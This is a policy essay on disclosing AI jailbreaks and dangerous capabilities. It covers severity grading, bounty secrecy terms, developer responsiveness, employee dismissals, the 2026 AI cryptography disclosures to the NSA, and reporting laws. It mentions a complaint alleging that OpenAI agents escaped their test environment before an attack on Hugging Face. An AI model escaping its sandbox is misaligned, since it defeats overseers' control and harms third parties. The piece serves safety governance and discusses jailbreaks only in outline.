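The grader can raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough on its own, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes significantly worse when combined with others that haven't been fixed.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the baseline changes. If someone had jailbroken a model and got it to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large. If the technique found only this flaw, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total. But the grader could then raise the level, because Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that justifies a higher one.

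If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets exactly the same answer, the jailbreak scores 0. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops there.

Something similar may have happened to Anthropic's own rules within two months. In July, Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to refuse to find flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. In September, it released Fable 5.1, which lets any user search source code for flaws. Better rival models probably made the change easier, though security researchers had also complained that the filters were stopping their work.

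Comparison with existing tools guards against overreaction, because an older model may freely give the same frightening answer as a new one. But it can also hide a gradual rise in danger. If every developer uses its rivals' models as the baseline, each release makes the next look less remarkable, and attackers can become much more capable without any jailbreak scoring highly. Shevlane and Dafoe saw a related problem with researchers who publish risky work because someone else soon will. They advised researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

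A different problem with the discoverability axis is that the score depends partly on what the tester does. If she reports a jailbreak in confidence, it scores zero on that axis and may get a slower response as a result. If she publishes it, both the score and the danger increase. A score of zero is also accurate only if her silence keeps the technique from attackers, who may have found it themselves.

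The four axes also leave out how many developers are affected. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a competing scheme, counts the models and vendors a technique works on, and scores a technique higher if it works on ten models than if it works on one. That count is at least as useful as severity for deciding whom to tell.

### Who should do the grading?

Developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by criteria that outsiders can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a flaw one company puts in its top category might barely interest another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers. These developers still dispute its severity ratings and set their own timetables for fixes.

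The CJS scale improves on this because its axes are public. Its floor helps less than it seems to, because it stops a developer from arguing the final level down but still lets the developer choose the four scores, and a zero for capability gain determines the level by itself. The September system card says that Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That statement is clear in terms of the card's own scale, but it would also be true if there were several jailbreaks at level 3.

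The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will struggle to win trust. It proposes moving the work to an existing standards group, preferably OWASP, a software-security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, along with people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the NSA, so the move would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

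CNAS would give the job to the US government. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry, and grade it on four axes of their own: how universal it is, whether it still works in long conversations and when the model acts on its own, how dangerous the content is, and how many people could get it. Government testers would have less reason than a developer to give a low grade. But the NSA would be judging attack techniques it might want to use, the same conflict of interest critics see in its role in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

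Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to grade jailbreaks against a common standard, with input from all the leading developers. Until then, they would let testers appeal to an outside expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include each such case in published statistics. The appeal process seems the most useful of the proposals in the short term, because it needs no new institution and would expose habitual undergrading. The expert should first repeat the comparison with other models, since the capability gain score depends on it.

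Even a trusted grader could give a jailbreak only a numerical score. Software security has long used a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and Resilient Cyber describes how the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on it. The scores didn't show whether attackers were using a flaw or whether the affected machine was exposed to them. A jailbreak score has the same weakness, because a technique that is a nuisance in a shop's customer-service chatbot is an emergency in a model that can operate a power company's computers.

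### How the differences change the disclosure order

If a tester has jailbroken one model that runs on its developer's servers, the custom for disclosing software flaws needs little change. The developer should hear first because only it can alter the filter. Users have nothing to install, so the developer should need only days or weeks to make the fix, and 90 days is probably too generous.

If the same technique works on several developers' models, a fix by one developer doesn't protect the others' models. All of the developers need the details at about the same time, including any whose model the tester hasn't tried but has good reason to think is vulnerable.

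A finding about the capability itself is different, because even a perfect filter on one model protects people only until someone releases an equally able model without one. Hospitals, water companies and software makers need that time to prepare, and they can do so without seeing the jailbreak. If they learn of the capability only after the developer has finished its own repairs, they may have lost most of that time. Some could also use the model to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

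The developer's claim to hear first is even weaker once the model's weights have been released. It can help check the finding, stop offering the download and change its next model, but it can't protect anyone from the copies already in use. Defenders, or an official body that can reach them, then have a better claim. Before the release, a tester with early access should tell the developer immediately, before anyone else, because it can still decide not to publish the weights.

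Because danger is a matter of degree, whoever first hears about a capability also needs a way to judge how dangerous it is. A report that a model "can write exploits" could frighten a government into acting against something older models do every day. The tester should therefore try the same task on a few weaker or freely available models and include the results. If those models do equally well, there is little reason to alarm anyone beyond the developer. If they fail and the developer still rates the finding as minor, the tester has good reason to take it to someone else who can repeat the test.

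## What speaks for and against telling the developer first?

A developer can usually do more about a finding, and do it sooner, than anyone else. But most developers give outsiders no proper way to report a jailbreak, and the two that pay for reports require long-term silence in return. Outsiders can also rarely tell whether a report led to a fix. Telling the developer first is still a good default when the model runs on the developer's own servers, as long as the tester remains free to tell someone else later, but many testers sign agreements that give up that freedom.

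### What a developer can do with a report

The researcher with the water-plant plan has one conversation and doesn't know how typical it is. The developer can run her prompts a thousand times and learn whether the model produces the plan nine times in ten or once in two hundred. It can also repeat the test on a copy of the model without safeguards and on last year's model, and pay a control-systems engineer to assess whether the plan would work. If it wouldn't, no official has to decide what to do about it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* recommends that reports state how often the bad output appears, but someone with an ordinary subscription will struggle to produce a reliable figure.

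The developer also holds records of what other users have asked, so it can search them for earlier uses of her technique and close the accounts involved. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024 that identify state-linked groups and give the number of accounts it banned. A government could run such a search only by demanding customers' conversations from the company.

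A developer may hold records that nobody reads. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the attack on Hugging Face, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment. The state has not yet proved this, but the complaint also cites OpenAI's own account that it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

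Of the possible recipients, only the developer can withdraw a model worldwide, and it can act fast once it decides to. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can withdraw a model version worldwide, and that it did so in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, says it can do the same within 12 hours and that it has rehearsed this. Both companies were describing themselves, though, and excessive flattery is much easier to admit to than help with a weapon.

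Finally, a report to one developer can stay within a small team. The Meltdown embargo broke partly because so many companies had to prepare fixes. Handling a jailbreak of one hosted model may require only the people who maintain its filters and a specialist to judge the output. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes incident response as primarily the job of the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams, with government agencies joining in serious cases.

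Even the critics accept much of this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and their proposals would still inform the developer at once. They complain about whether the report reaches the developer, what the tester has to sign, and who checks the result.

### Where an outsider can send a jailbreak

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the routes that leading developers offered. They found concrete ones only at OpenAI and Anthropic.

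| Developer | Route for an outsider's jailbreak | Terms or drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for weapons | Paid bounty, for accepted participants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, for cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid | No confidentiality agreement; publication once the timing is coordinated |
| OpenAI, for weapons | Paid bounty, for accepted participants | The agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
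| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No way to describe the method, and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | A report in October 2025 drew only an automatic reply |
| Meta | None, because its programme excludes jailbreaks | The Future of Life Institute describes it differently |

In the SpaceXAI case, Barton-Cooper wrote to the address that the company's own bounty page gives for problems with its models. This is worse than a misdirected email, because an outsider following the company's instructions would probably have used the same address.

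The two accounts of Meta conflict. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists among Meta's achievements that its "bug bounties cover catastrophic risk factors". Evidence collection for the index ended in early June, two months before Barton-Cooper and Gleave published, so the terms may have changed in between. Meta could also be paying for reports of some catastrophic risks while excluding jailbreaks as such. A tester with a finding about a Meta model should read the current terms before relying on either account.

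Google relies on reports made inside the product instead of a disclosure programme because, in its view, jailbreaks take long-term work to fix. This reasoning has some merit, since a jailbreak can come back in slightly different forms and a bounty could pay for each one. But it only affects when to close a case or pay a reward, and Google could do neither and still offer a private form with a box for describing the method. At present, people who use its feedback buttons don't even get an acknowledgement.

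When the official route fails, well-connected testers use their contacts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people on the relevant teams personally to get attention for their findings. A graduate student with an equally serious finding may not know anyone on those teams.

According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers either don't report flaws or tell one developer and overlook others whose systems probably share the problem. One reason is the risk of breaking a developer's terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that in February 2025 no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers. Longpre and Appel propose a safe harbour, in which a developer promises not to take legal action unless it has evidence that the tester broke its published rules for research. They also want testers to be able to report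 anonymously and still follow the fix's progress, which a company email address doesn't allow.

### What bounty contracts forbid

A developer that offers a bounty has asked for reports and set aside money for them, so it will probably read the ones it receives. But applicants must first be accepted, and the programmes have often lasted only a month or two and covered a specific product or type of attack.

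The confidentiality terms, which have no end date, affect the disclosure order most because they may prevent a participant from telling anyone except the developer. A participant who finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons can't tell a government about it without the developer's consent, even if the developer gives the finding a low grade and doesn't fix it. It's also unclear whether she may tell a second developer that the same technique works on its model.

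Developers have a serious reason to require secrecy. If a participant publishes a working method before the fix, anyone can use it. Some secrecy about the method makes sense afterwards too, because a small variation may get past the new filter, and the original may still work on a rival's model. It is much harder to justify hiding that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long it stayed open. Nobody can build a weapon from that information, but it could embarrass a company that advertises how well its models withstand testing.

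The terms may also cause some of the leaks they are meant to prevent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X rather than agree never to disclose them. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the agreement testers had to sign. One said the work interested them but signing was "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence of how many capable testers stay away, but Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, makes the same objection. She asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

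Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks shows that a developer can accept reports on looser terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened it because the government had just shut off Fable 5, not because cyberattacks are worse than biological weapons. The order of events fits that explanation. An innocent explanation is also possible, because a leaked biological method could do permanent damage, while software makers can often patch the flaws that a cyber jailbreak uncovers. That difference would justify more secrecy about biological prompts and outputs, but not a ban on telling a government.

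### Do developers act on what outsiders find?

The broadest evidence comes from four researchers led by Stephen Casper, in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. They then narrowed the list:

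1. They kept 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety policies.
2. Of those, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the team had set in advance.
3. For each of the 179, they searched for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding.

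They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86 percent.

Developers may have acted on some of the 86 percent of warnings that the study counts as getting no response. If a developer reads an evaluator's report, retrains its filter the same week, and mentions only "improved safeguards" in its next release notes, the study counts that as no response because the company didn't connect the fix to the report. The sample also consists of published work, so it leaves out jailbreaks that testers reported privately and developers quietly fixed, which is where telling the developer first should work best. The study does show that an outsider usually can't find out whether a finding led to anything, so a tester has to decide whether to go to someone else without knowing if the developer acted.

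The same study should also lower expectations of the alternatives, because publishing a finding where officials can read it evidently doesn't make them do much about it. Casper and his colleagues could document that policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

Most findings come from developers' own testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish with their models, and found that 68 percent were internal. Developers also fund some of the outside evaluators they cite. Contracted evaluators can often publish only after the company has reviewed and perhaps redacted their work, and Charnock and colleagues note that some contracts contain an exit clause that lets the developer keep adverse findings from the public altogether. OpenAI writes in *A shared playbook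 for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that independent evaluations "play a critical role in strengthening the safety ecosystem", but this general statement doesn't commit the company to acting on any particular result.

### Would a developer rather not know?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that this fear could discourage developers from documenting risks. Developers do care about liability. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. It later withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill.

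This shows that developers have a motive to ignore reports, but nobody has shown that a developer ignored a particular report for that reason. An understaffed team would send the same automatic reply.

Ignoring a report may also expose a developer to legal risk. The tester keeps a copy of the email, and a jury may think worse of a company that never opened it than of one that tried to fix the problem and failed. The California complaint accuses OpenAI both of testing models "it knew to be dangerous" and of overlooking signs that they had escaped. Developers can't currently be sure that a prompt, documented fix will count in their favour in court. They would have a stronger reason to answer reports if it clearly did.

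### Testers on the payroll

Employees report to the developer first almost by definition, since their work belongs to it. Whether they can also report to anyone outside depends on what happens to people who try, which is why the dismissal of three OpenAI safety staff in autumn 2026 drew so much attention.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had been a programme manager on the safety team. On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and OpenAI answered the next day.

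OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not said what information was involved.

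The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says that communicating with METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. All three deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of GPT-6 Astra to the news site The Information.

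Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this. All the specific details come from people with a grievance, and OpenAI may be unable to publish its evidence without revealing the information it wants to protect. Wang says the stated reason had nothing to do with METR, which could mean that there were separate breaches or that OpenAI was looking for a pretext. Whoever is right, OpenAI employees who deal with outside evaluators now know that a colleague in that role lost his job and says it was over his conversations with an evaluator. Because they don't know which rule he broke, they will probably say less to evaluators.

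California's SB 53 gives such people some protection. It covers reports to a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, as well as to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and these reports can include evidence that the developer has violated SB 53 itself. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), published by METR, summarizes the Californian and European rules for developers' staff.

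The protection has a gap that affects the OpenAI dispute. Telling an outside evaluator such as METR something is not in itself a protected report, because an evaluator is neither the Attorney General nor a federal authority. The law also covers only safety staff, so an engineer on another team who comes across a dangerous capability would have to rely on older, more general employment law. Even a good written policy may do little to protect staff in a hostile workplace. The Future of Life Institute rates Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but says that Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

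### What developers promise to tell governments

If testers can't easily report a finding to anyone but the developer, much depends on whether the developer passes it on. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for promises to do so in companies' published policies. It found one each at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and none at OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Chinese developers must by law report unlawful content and misuse of their models to the authorities, but these rules are mainly about controlling information and don't deal directly with catastrophic risks.

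Anthropic's promise was the firmer of the two. The company said it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level, a baseline standard. The promise applied based on the model's overall rating, so it would not require a second notice if an outsider jailbroke a model already above the baseline. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and the Future of Life Institute criticised the new version for weakening a commitment to pause development.

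Google's wording leaves it several ways to avoid sharing information. The model must have reached one of the capability levels that Google defines as critical, and Google must judge that the risk to overall public safety is both material and unmitigated. Even then, Google only "aims" to share relevant information, where doing so would make frontier AI safer. Suppose the water-plant researcher had used a Google model, and Google had responded with a new filter that it considered adequate. The risk would count as mitigated and the promise would no longer apply, although the water companies would still have good reason to prepare for the next model that can do the same.

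Loose wording is normal across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" important steps or take them "as appropriate", and it was unclear who had the final say. The study assessed only the written policies, so a company might behave better or worse than its policy.

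Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because nobody can list in advance every finding that a government should hear about. But SB 53 may unintentionally encourage it. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published policy, so a precise promise is riskier for a company than a vague one. A law that set a minimum duty to notify would remove the advantage of being vague. Without such a law, outsiders can only keep asking companies to commit, as the Future of Life Institute was still doing in July 2026, when it urged OpenAI to commit to telling authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

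### Would the proposed remedies work?

People who find software flaws learned to set a deadline for publishing them after companies had failed to act on reports for years. A deadline for fixing a jailbreak needs a different threat, because the developer will correctly guess that no responsible tester would publish a working method for making a weapon. The tester can more credibly say that on a given date she will send everything to a government and to other affected developers, and tell the public only that a serious jailbreak of this model remains unfixed.

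Developers should also have a much shorter deadline for sending a reply from a person. In 2000, Rain Forest Puppy gave software makers five working days to reply. Under the same rule, Barton-Cooper could have taken his chemical-weapons finding elsewhere within a week. Nobody has tested either kind of deadline on AI developers, but the software record gives some reason to expect that they would respond.

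A tester who has signed a bounty agreement can't set a deadline, so the contracts have to change first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but let participants describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Participants could also inform governments and any developer whose models share the weakness. More recipients would raise the risk of leaks, and an official who reads an alarming report without context may overreact. Developers could reduce both risks by naming the government office that may receive reports and attaching their own assessment. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement to share vulnerabilities with each other, but it is unclear how much they use it, and a tester can't check whether the developer shared the one she found. An exception in her contract would let her share it herself. Developers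 would lose very little by adding this exception, so it is the best remedy to start with.

Published grading rules would help a tester predict whether a developer will take her finding seriously, and notice when it hasn't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the rules to be detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply. Publishing that much detail is easier for cyberattacks, where Anthropic's draft scale is already public, than for biology, where an attacker could learn what to ask for from a precise list of the most dangerous answers. Developers could show the sensitive parts only to vetted graders. But even an accurate grade doesn't oblige anyone to act, so published rules are most useful alongside a deadline that shortens as severity rises.

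A right to escalate, like the one Charnock and colleagues propose for embedded evaluators, suits people who already work inside the company or under contract to it. At OpenAI, such a right would have helped only if it had been specific. Evaluators and the staff who deal with them need a written list of what they may discuss and with whom, and a named person who can rule on doubtful cases before anyone shares information. The company would then find it easier to prove a real breach, and an employee accused of one could cite the list in their defence.

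## What speaks for and against telling a government first?

A government can warn people a developer can't reach, and it can compare reports from several companies. But it can also keep a capability for its own spies, or stop useful research because of a report it hasn't checked. Few laws require developers to report a dangerous capability before it causes harm, so most reports are voluntary, and developers will make fewer if they regret the last one. The most detailed example comes from late 2026, when AI companies told US agencies that their models had found weaknesses in encryption that people use every day.

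### The cryptography disclosures of 2026

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that seem too hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest methods in wide use, is safe only while nobody can quickly work out which two prime numbers multiply to make a very large number. A big enough quantum computer could do this, so NIST has published replacement standards, known as post-quantum cryptography, based on different mathematics. Switching takes years. US agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to finish, according to *Feds*, a report by Matishak and Martin (2026) for the news site The Record.

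AI companies also test their models on this mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so Anthropic could publish without exposing anyone.

Other results did affect systems in use. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months. VandeHei doesn't name his sources.

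On 2 December, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Eight large technology companies backed the advice the same day, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

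Nobody named the affected methods. The NSA's guidance told operators to remove several methods that it had never approved for these networks, including some that cryptocurrencies use, but it didn't say that anyone had broken them. Anthropic had published separate research two days earlier on a theoretical quantum attack against some of the new standards, and readers couldn't tell whether the NSA meant that attack. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that the matter was urgent, but that he couldn't give all the details. His post, reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), pointed readers to RSA and to elliptic curves, another common method.

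Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls this a "messy and confusing disclosure process". Without clear information, people spread rumours, including one that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports that Bitcoin lost more than a fifth of its value.

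Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) tried to ease concerns with a joint statement on 5 December. They said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the US government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to the statement, the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, instead of several years later.

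The companies did not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. Withholding the methods protects the public. Keeping the dates private may also help, since rivals could use them to judge how fast the work is going, but it prevents outsiders from calculating how long the government and the companies kept the discoveries secret.

### The reported request to pause

The joint statement didn't mention a pause, although newspapers had been writing about one for two days. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises that story and places the request some weeks earlier. Wheatley writes that Anthropic stopped in October and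 that Google and OpenAI followed in November, but he also dates the order to the week of the NSA's warning. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all the companies complied.

The NSA disputed these reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). All the accounts of the request rely on unnamed sources. But they agree on the main point, and a request for a pause fits the agency's known worries, so the agency probably did make the request in some form.

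Reuters reported on 6 December, two days before the NSA's denial, that the agency was considering going further. According to Wheatley's summary of the story, researchers at private companies would need US security clearances to continue this work, commercial models would have to be worse at finding weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would see any new code-breaking discovery first. Reuters could not say how the agency would enforce these plans.

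Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, had already objected to slowing the research. In Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and accepts that companies should be careful about disclosure when defenders need time. But she distinguishes such caution from slowing discovery itself. People trust modern encryption because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and no one can assume that a mathematical result will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's future.

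Her argument is strong against a long pause. Some experts estimate that China's best models are only about 90 days behind the leading American ones. If so, Chinese researchers could reach the same mathematical results whatever American companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses within months, which also suggests that somebody else will soon.

This argument against a pause is weaker for the other danger officials had in mind, that China might steal the work. A pause of a few weeks, while the company tightens its security and the government assesses the first results, could help even if rivals keep working, because thieves can't take results that don't exist yet. Once access is tightly restricted, though, a pause adds little protection against theft and deprives defenders of the early warning that the research provides.

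Requiring clearances looks like an overreaction, even given what officials knew in December. It would probably shut foreign staff out of the research, including some who wrote it, and it would not bind laboratories abroad. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that both industry and independent experts thought such controls would harm national security.

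The plans could also lead to fewer reports. No general US law appears to have required Anthropic or OpenAI to tell the government about these weaknesses. If a company tells the NSA about a discovery and then loses control of the research, its rivals may wait longer before reporting their own discoveries.

### What only a state can do

The companies had good reason to go to the government, because encryption has no single maker who can fix it. If the problem is in the mathematics, banks, browser makers, hospitals and phone companies all have to replace what they use. Anthropic can write to its customers, but most of these organisations have no reason to read a warning about their encryption from an AI company. The agencies could warn them all at once and were more likely to get a response.

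A government can also compare reports from different developers. VandeHei's account suggests that the NSA and CAISI heard from three companies. A single company might have taken its result for a fluke, but officials could see that the ability was becoming common and that keeping one company's model off the market would not remove the danger. A tester who finds that one chatbot can plan an attack on a water plant can try a few other public models, but she can't test unreleased ones.

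Intelligence agencies sometimes know whether anyone is in a position to use a finding. The NSA said in its warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. That makes a long embargo more harmful than it would be for an ordinary software flaw. Suppose a hospital sends patient records over an old encrypted connection in September 2026, and a foreign agency stores the traffic. If the hospital changes its encryption in 2027, that protects only the records it sends afterward. The agency can still read the September records if it learns to break the old method in 2030. A software patch can't undo past theft either, but here the agency can't yet read what it stored, and the hospital has no way to stop it from doing so later.

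Such knowledge can also prevent overreaction. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was real, but that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it and the public generally should not worry about their bank accounts. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse also cleared up confusion with Anthropic's published work, saying the two were "not in the same ballpark". An AI company could have said the same things, but readers would have wondered whether it was protecting its share price.

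Governments can also compel action, though less than people often assume. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it has no similar general power over a town's water company, which it can only advise. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instead directs CISA and other agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. This help may do more for the water company than an order to improve its security, which it might not have the staff to obey.

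### How a government can misuse a report

The NSA both breaks other countries' codes and protects America's. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that an outsider never knows whether it is "the sword or the shield calling the shots". A weakness in common encryption would be among the most valuable things a tester could give the agency.

In this case the NSA did warn people, and sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. That counts against the simplest fear, which is that an intelligence agency will keep secret whatever it receives. But the agency did not name any algorithm, and its targets will need years to switch, so it could still use the weaknesses in the meantime. There is no public evidence that it has. It also had little chance of keeping the weaknesses secret, because at least two large companies already knew about them and could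 have published. A lone researcher who reports something to the NSA has much less influence than those companies over what happens next.

Governments can also act on weak evidence. Officials shut off access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 over an alleged jailbreak that its developer considered narrow. The evidence may be harder to check for models covered by Executive Order 14409, because the order makes the tests of their hacking ability classified. Agencies share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is over the threshold without learning why.

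Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Under the order, developers and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who get early access to a powerful model. A security firm on that list can find and fix its clients' weaknesses weeks before a competitor can, so officials have something valuable to hand out. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, an officially voluntary programme can already keep a product off the market. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a company that suspects unfair treatment can't sue under it.

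Telling a government first also means that more people find out. Six offices share responsibility for designing the testing framework, and the order lets others join. Each has staff, computers and contractors that a spy could target. The encryption secret was still kept for months, even with at least two agencies and probably three companies involved. Newspapers eventually reported that weaknesses existed and that the NSA had asked for a pause, but the methods don't appear to have leaked. This is only one case, and the NSA is unusually practised at keeping secrets, so a smaller agency might do worse.

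### What the law requires developers to report

Most current rules apply after something has gone wrong. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade news site The Paypers. Developers can voluntarily sign the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign.

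| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally | The same office | A summary every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets |
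| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A critical safety incident | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU code | Signatories with the most advanced models | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU code | The same signatories | A new model, or evidence that undermines an earlier risk assessment | The AI Office | Around the time the model goes on the market, then in updates |
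| Order 14409, early access | Developers that volunteer | An unreleased model with advanced hacking ability | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Order 14409, clearinghouse | Companies that volunteer | A flaw in software | The Treasury-led clearinghouse, Gold Eagle | No deadline |

Suppose the researcher with the water-plant plan tells the developer, and the developer agrees she is right. Nobody has attacked a plant, so the incident rules in California, New York and Europe don't apply. California's quarterly summaries cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, but she found the problem in a public product. The federal early-access scheme is for models that haven't been released, and Gold Eagle handles software flaws. Only the European code might cover her finding, if it is serious enough to undermine the developer's argument that the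 model's risks are acceptable. The developer would then have to revise its report to the AI Office, but without the deadline of a day or two that the code sets for the worst incidents.

None of these rules places a duty on the researcher. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to its emergency office, but she has no such incident to report.

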